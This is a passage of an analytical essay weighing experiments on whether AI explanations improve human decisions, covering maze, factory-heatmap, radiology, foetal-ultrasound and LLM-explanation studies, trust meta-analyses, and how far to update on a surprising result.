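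The evidence that explanations help *more* on hard mazes is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and did not test the difference between hard and easy ones. The reduction was 1.74 in hard mazes and 0.16 in easy ones. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of about 1.6, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.7. The fourth study used only hard mazes, so it can't be used to compare the two.

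Whether explanations help more in hard mazes could also depend on the scale. Suppose that, without explanations, people follow wrong advice 50% of the time in hard mazes and 4% of the time in easy ones. If explanations divide the odds of following it by three in both, these rates fall to 25% and about 1.4%. There is no interaction in log-odds, but the benefit in percentage points is almost ten times as large in hard mazes. A designer who wants fewer errors should care about the percentage points. Easy mazes probably left little overreliance to remove, because the team kept only those that everyone in a small pre-test had solved alone.

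The second study has a different weakness, which is that it did not randomly assign participants to an explanation. The team recruited 170 people later to read the path in words and compared them with the 170 from the first study who had seen highlights. Both groups came from the same online platform under the same entry rules. The effect is large enough that differences between the groups probably don't explain all of it, but a randomised comparison would have cost little more.

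Researchers can also find moderators after they have seen the data. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the effect of explanations in hard mazes would depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The data didn't support this, with an estimated interaction of 0.35 and an interval from −0.76 to 1.49. They then found such an interaction in medium mazes, in an analysis they label exploratory. The Data Colada bloggers suspect that many published interactions arise from this kind of search, so a new experiment should test the medium-maze result before anyone relies on it.

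The appendix discloses that, before the maze studies, the team had preregistered two studies with similar predictions, in which people answered questions about one paragraph of Wikipedia or five. The effects did not look large, so the team stopped well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the results. Their explanation is that five paragraphs are easy to skim, and many participants did say that they had skimmed or searched the text. That may be right, but the team also suggests that the medium mazes were not hard enough. If researchers can call a task too easy whenever explanations fail to help, no result will count against the theory. A fairer test would measure difficulty beforehand, for example by how long people take without help, and use that to predict where explanations should help.

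It is also unclear how many real explanations resemble a highlighted path. Someone who sees the path cross a wall knows that the AI's answer is unsupported, but a loan officer can't tell from a SHAP chart whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their result applies most directly to tasks where people can check an answer much faster than they can find it, such as confirming a quotation in a long document once the AI has pointed to the page.

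## Judging a new study that reports a benefit or a failure

The main result of most new experiments on explanations is that the explanations helped, made no difference or did harm. A reader can judge how much to believe that result by asking five questions in order.

1. Which groups did the researchers compare?
2. What outcome did they measure? Trust and confidence are not accuracy, and there is more than one kind of accuracy.
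3. How precise is the estimate?
4. Could the researchers or a journal have picked this result from several?
5. How similar are the task, people and explanation to those in earlier experiments?

The first thing to check is what the study compared, because only a comparison of AI assistance with and without explanations isolates what the explanations add. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of people working with AI, reports larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). But those gains include the effect of the AI's advice. They were also larger when the AI alone outperformed people alone (p = 0.007), so the studies with explanations may simply have had better AI.

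*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, describes a similar problem in single experiments. In earlier papers, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but the AI alone would have done better than both.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, makes the right comparison, between AI advice with and without an explanation. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. They all saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. In a second experiment with the same design, 113 radiologists looked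 for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

The heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3). The standard errors imply SMDs of about 1.0 and 0.5, far above Haag's average of 0.09.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of defective items that people catch and the percentage of faultless items that they pass. Only 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, so each of these images counts about six times as much as a faultless one. The plain accuracy in the table is recalculated from the published figures.

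| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Plain accuracy | 93% | 99% | 71% | 79% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

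The radiologists gained more than the workers in plain accuracy (8 points against 5). With the heatmap, they raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions. Whether they beat the AI also depends on the measure. With heatmaps, their balanced accuracy was slightly above the AI's 82.2%, but their plain accuracy was 11 points below its 90%.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the gain. If the true effect were 0.09 in both places, about one factory experiment in a thousand would give a result this high, and about one radiology experiment in sixty. If true effects vary between settings with an SD of 0.19, the radiology result is unremarkable, but the factory result is still rare. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high, as significant results from small samples tend to be. Senoner and colleagues call the factory experiment well powered because the effect was large, but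 it is circular to judge a study's power from the effect it observed. With 48 people, the experiment had 80% power only for an SMD of about 0.8 or more. The team couldn't recruit a larger group because the shift had only 56 workers.

Selective reporting is less of a worry here than in most studies because the team preregistered its hypotheses and exclusion rules. The results also held when the team added back participants who had run out of time or given every image the same answer.

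Expertise doesn't seem to be the main reason for the large effect. When the team repeated the factory task with non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. This is reported as slightly smaller than the effect on factory workers, but the 1.4-point difference has an interval from about −4 to 7, so experts could benefit more than non-experts, or less.

The display in the control group probably matters more. A worker who rejected every board with a score below 90 and passed the rest would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only the score reached 88.6%, so they would have done better by following this rule. About 7.0 of the 7.7 points gained with the heatmap only brought workers up to the accuracy of the rule. For the radiologists, the corresponding figure was 3.1 of the 4.7 points. Neither group was told how accurate the AI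 was. A plain "defect suspected" label, with a note on the AI's accuracy, might have produced much of the same gain.

The heatmap also shows people where to look, which a quality score doesn't, although Senoner and colleagues argue that it adds no information from the AI's perspective. A worker with about ten seconds per board can check the marked spot for a missing component, much as someone can follow a highlighted path through a maze and see it cross a wall. Workers with heatmaps overruled more of the AI's errors, while radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer, perhaps because a shadow on an X-ray is harder to check than a missing component.

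However, both experiments provide little evidence about errors. The AI's published detection rates imply that it was wrong on only five images in each, and recruiting more people wouldn't have increased that number. A follow-up could give a third group the plain label to test how much of the gain comes from a clearer display. It could also give a fourth group placebo heatmaps that mark random spots.

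### Ten clinicians and a small average gain

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. Clinicians normally measure the head instead of estimating age by eye, so none of the participants had trained for this task. Each first judged 65 images without help. At least a day later, they did the task again with the model's estimate. After at least another day, they did it with both the estimate and an explanation, which showed similar parts of images from the model's training data.

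Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The model's own mean error was 9.4 days. The paper reports p = 0.6 for the explanation, from a test that treats the two stages as if they involved different people. It also lists each clinician's change, which allows a paired analysis. In that analysis, error fell by an average of 1.4 days with the explanation (p = 0.35), with a 95% interval from a 1.7-day increase to a 4.5-day reduction. The SMD is about 0.25, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.8. So the estimate from this apparent failure is well above Haag's average, and the interval is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm.

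Nicolson and colleagues put more emphasis on the differences between clinicians. Six improved with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The standard deviation of the changes was 4.3 days.

Some of that spread is noise, because an average over 65 images is imprecise. The errors on single images had an SD of 19.8 days for unaided clinicians and 14.4 days for the model. Suppose the SD was 15 days for clinicians with the model's help, and that errors at the two stages were unrelated. Even if explanations did nothing, the changes would then have an SD of

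√(2 × 15² / 65) = 2.6 days

With an SD of 15 days, noise from the images alone would give ten clinicians a spread of at least 4.3 days less than 1% of the time. With an SD of 19.8 days, it would do so about 12% of the time. The real noise is probably lower than either calculation suggests, because the clinicians seem to have judged the same images each time, and an image that is hard once tends to be hard again. The spread among clinicians is therefore probably larger than this noise would produce.

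The explanations still may not have caused the improvement. Everyone saw them last, and nobody repeated the task without them, so we don't know how much each clinician would have changed anyway. The spread of clinicians' average errors shrank from 6.6 days to 4.2 when the explanations appeared. Together with the SD of the changes, this implies a correlation of about 0.8 between a clinician's error before the explanations and their later improvement. This pattern would appear if some clinicians did unusually badly at the second stage and then returned to normal.

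The same pattern would also appear if explanations persuaded sceptics to use a good model. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another stopped looking at the model's predictions because of the explanations, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between rating and change in error), but they gave those ratings afterwards. Nothing the team knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. A better test would randomly assign half the clinicians to repeat the stage without explanations, and check whether changes vary more in the group that gets explanations.

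### A paper on language-model explanations, before and after revision

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by large language models. The April version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that such explanations can strengthen people's reliance on AI without improving their performance, and sometimes undermine that performance. The August revision has a more neutral title and makes a weaker claim.

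The paradox comes mainly from an experiment in which 27 people answered visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The difference in accuracy between the last two steps has a p-value of 0.96, but the paper gives no confidence interval for it, so we can't tell how large a benefit the data rule out. People had also answered twice before they saw the explanation, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

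A second experiment tested each kind of help on a separate group of 20 people. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 16.2% of the time with a language-model explanation and 37.5% of the time with the AI's probability for each option. The April version treats the lower figure as a real disadvantage and attributes it to the effort of translating words into shapes. The revision reports that recovery from errors did not differ significantly among the four groups with AI help (p = 0.055).

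Falling just short of significance should not change anyone's mind much, and a 21-point gap could matter a great deal if it is real. But this gap is between the lowest (16.2%) and highest (37.5%) of four groups, and that difference tends to be large even when the groups are truly alike.

The comparison also has a problem because the explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability group saw answers from DCNet, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group. If Claude's wrong answers were more plausible than DCNet's, people would have corrected fewer of them even without explanations.

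The third experiment had a much more positive result. Eighty people, again 20 per group, answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a language-model explanation got 72.5%. The published effect size implies an SMD of about 1.5 and an interval of roughly 14 to 34 points around the 24-point gain. All the AI's answers came from the same model, so the comparison is fairer than the one with puzzles.

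The prompt asked the model to comment on every answer option, so the text may have worked partly as a tutorial on the question. About 16 of the 24 points came from people accepting correct answers more often, and 8 came from people correcting wrong ones.

The revision also reports a significant difference between the LSAT groups in recovery from errors, but it gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy (H = 22.30). Two different outcomes would almost never give identical statistics. The group percentages suggest that 22.30 belongs to accuracy. If each decision were independent, the statistic for recovery would be about 7, with p near 0.08. Cohen and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check this. Until then, the claim that accuracy improved is safer to accept than the claim that people became better at catching errors.

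### Why more trust does not mean better decisions

Researchers often measure whether explanations increase trust, which is easier to ask about than to observe. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). This result is not evidence about performance, because the only outcome was trust.

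The meaning of the correlation is also unclear. In an experiment, it could describe the link between being shown an explanation and trusting the AI, while in a survey it could describe the link between finding the AI easy to understand and trusting it. Survey respondents who simply like the system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis don't say how they converted differences between experimental groups into correlations, or whether they analyzed the two kinds of study separately.

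In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to see AI advice on car prices with or without a SHAP explanation. Trust had a correlation of 0.77 with perceived transparency, but only 0.10 with seeing an explanation (interval from about −0.04 to 0.23). A meta-analysis could use either number, but only the smaller one estimates the effect of explanations.

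The trust synthesis has other problems. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, but also that 30 of their 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews. The pooled correlation is 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, and its test statistic is 17.1 in a table but 7.68 in the text. The correlation also varies between studies, with an I² of 78%. Their τ² of 0.009 implies a prediction interval from about 0.01 to 0.39, so even if the average is right, explanations may be associated with almost no extra trust in some settings.

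If explanations do increase trust, people will follow the AI more often, which can do harm. If someone is right 70% of the time on a set of cases and the AI is right 60% of the time, always following the AI lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Matschak and colleagues created a situation like this by altering the cases so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's advice, and could change their answer. On average, they switched from wrong to right 0.60 times and from right to wrong 0.995 times. People who trusted the AI more made more switches of both kinds, but trust correlated more strongly with switching from right to wrong (0.26) than from wrong to right (0.17).

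The paper concludes that explanations increase overreliance by raising trust and shifting responsibility to the AI. But the study didn't randomise trust, and people who tend to follow advice may also tend to say they trust it. The randomised comparison is less clear, because the published correlations imply that explanations lowered net accuracy by about 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 1.4.

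Trust and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians' average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations, while their average error fell slightly. Neither change was significant, but measuring only trust would have suggested that the explanations were failing.

### How far one surprising result should move the estimate

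Suppose a new experiment with 50 people per group finds that explanations raise accuracy by 0.5 SDs. The standard error is 0.2, so the result is significant (p = 0.01). A reader who knows Haag's average of 0.09 should expect the true effect to be between 0.09 and 0.5. The more true effects vary between settings, the closer the reader's estimate should be to 0.5.

If those effects follow a bell curve with an SD of τ, the weight on the new result is

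weight = (τ² + 0.0014) / (τ² + 0.0014 + 0.2²)

The 0.0014 is the squared standard error of Haag's average. With the τ² of 0.035 reconstructed from his figures, the weight is 0.48, and the updated estimate is

0.09 + 0.48 × (0.5 − 0.09) = 0.29

The estimate for this setting therefore moves about halfway toward the new result. If the SD of scores is 10 percentage points, the expected gain is about 3 points instead of the reported 5. The next table shows how the estimate depends on τ, with the standard error of Haag's average held fixed.

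| τ | Updated effect in this setting | 95% interval | Updated average over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.18 | 0.104 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 0.101 |
| 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.56 | 0.098 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.094 |

The average over all settings barely changes in any row, because one study of 100 people adds little to 68 comparisons. When τ is large, a surprising result is stronger evidence about its own setting and weaker evidence about explanations in general. A reader who thinks the new task is unlike the earlier ones, as LSAT questions with language-model explanations may be, should use a larger τ, which puts less weight on the old average.

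The same calculation, with τ at 0.19, lowers the radiologists' SMD from 0.49 to about 0.29 and the factory workers' from 1.0 to about 0.35. The factory figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the similar result from non-experts. The calculation also assumes that effects follow a bell curve, which makes very large effects extremely rare. If a few kinds of explanation work far better than the rest, it shrinks their results too much.

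The update already allows for the exaggeration of significant results from a single experiment, but not for repeated attempts. If teams repeated the same experiment until they got a significant result and published only that one, an estimate of 0.5 would be weaker evidence, and the updated effect would be about 0.18 instead of 0.29. A preregistered replication is the best protection against this. Provided that both studies would have been made public whatever their results, a replication of the same size that also found 0.5 would raise the estimate for this setting to about 0.35, and one that found 0.1 would lower it to about 0.23.
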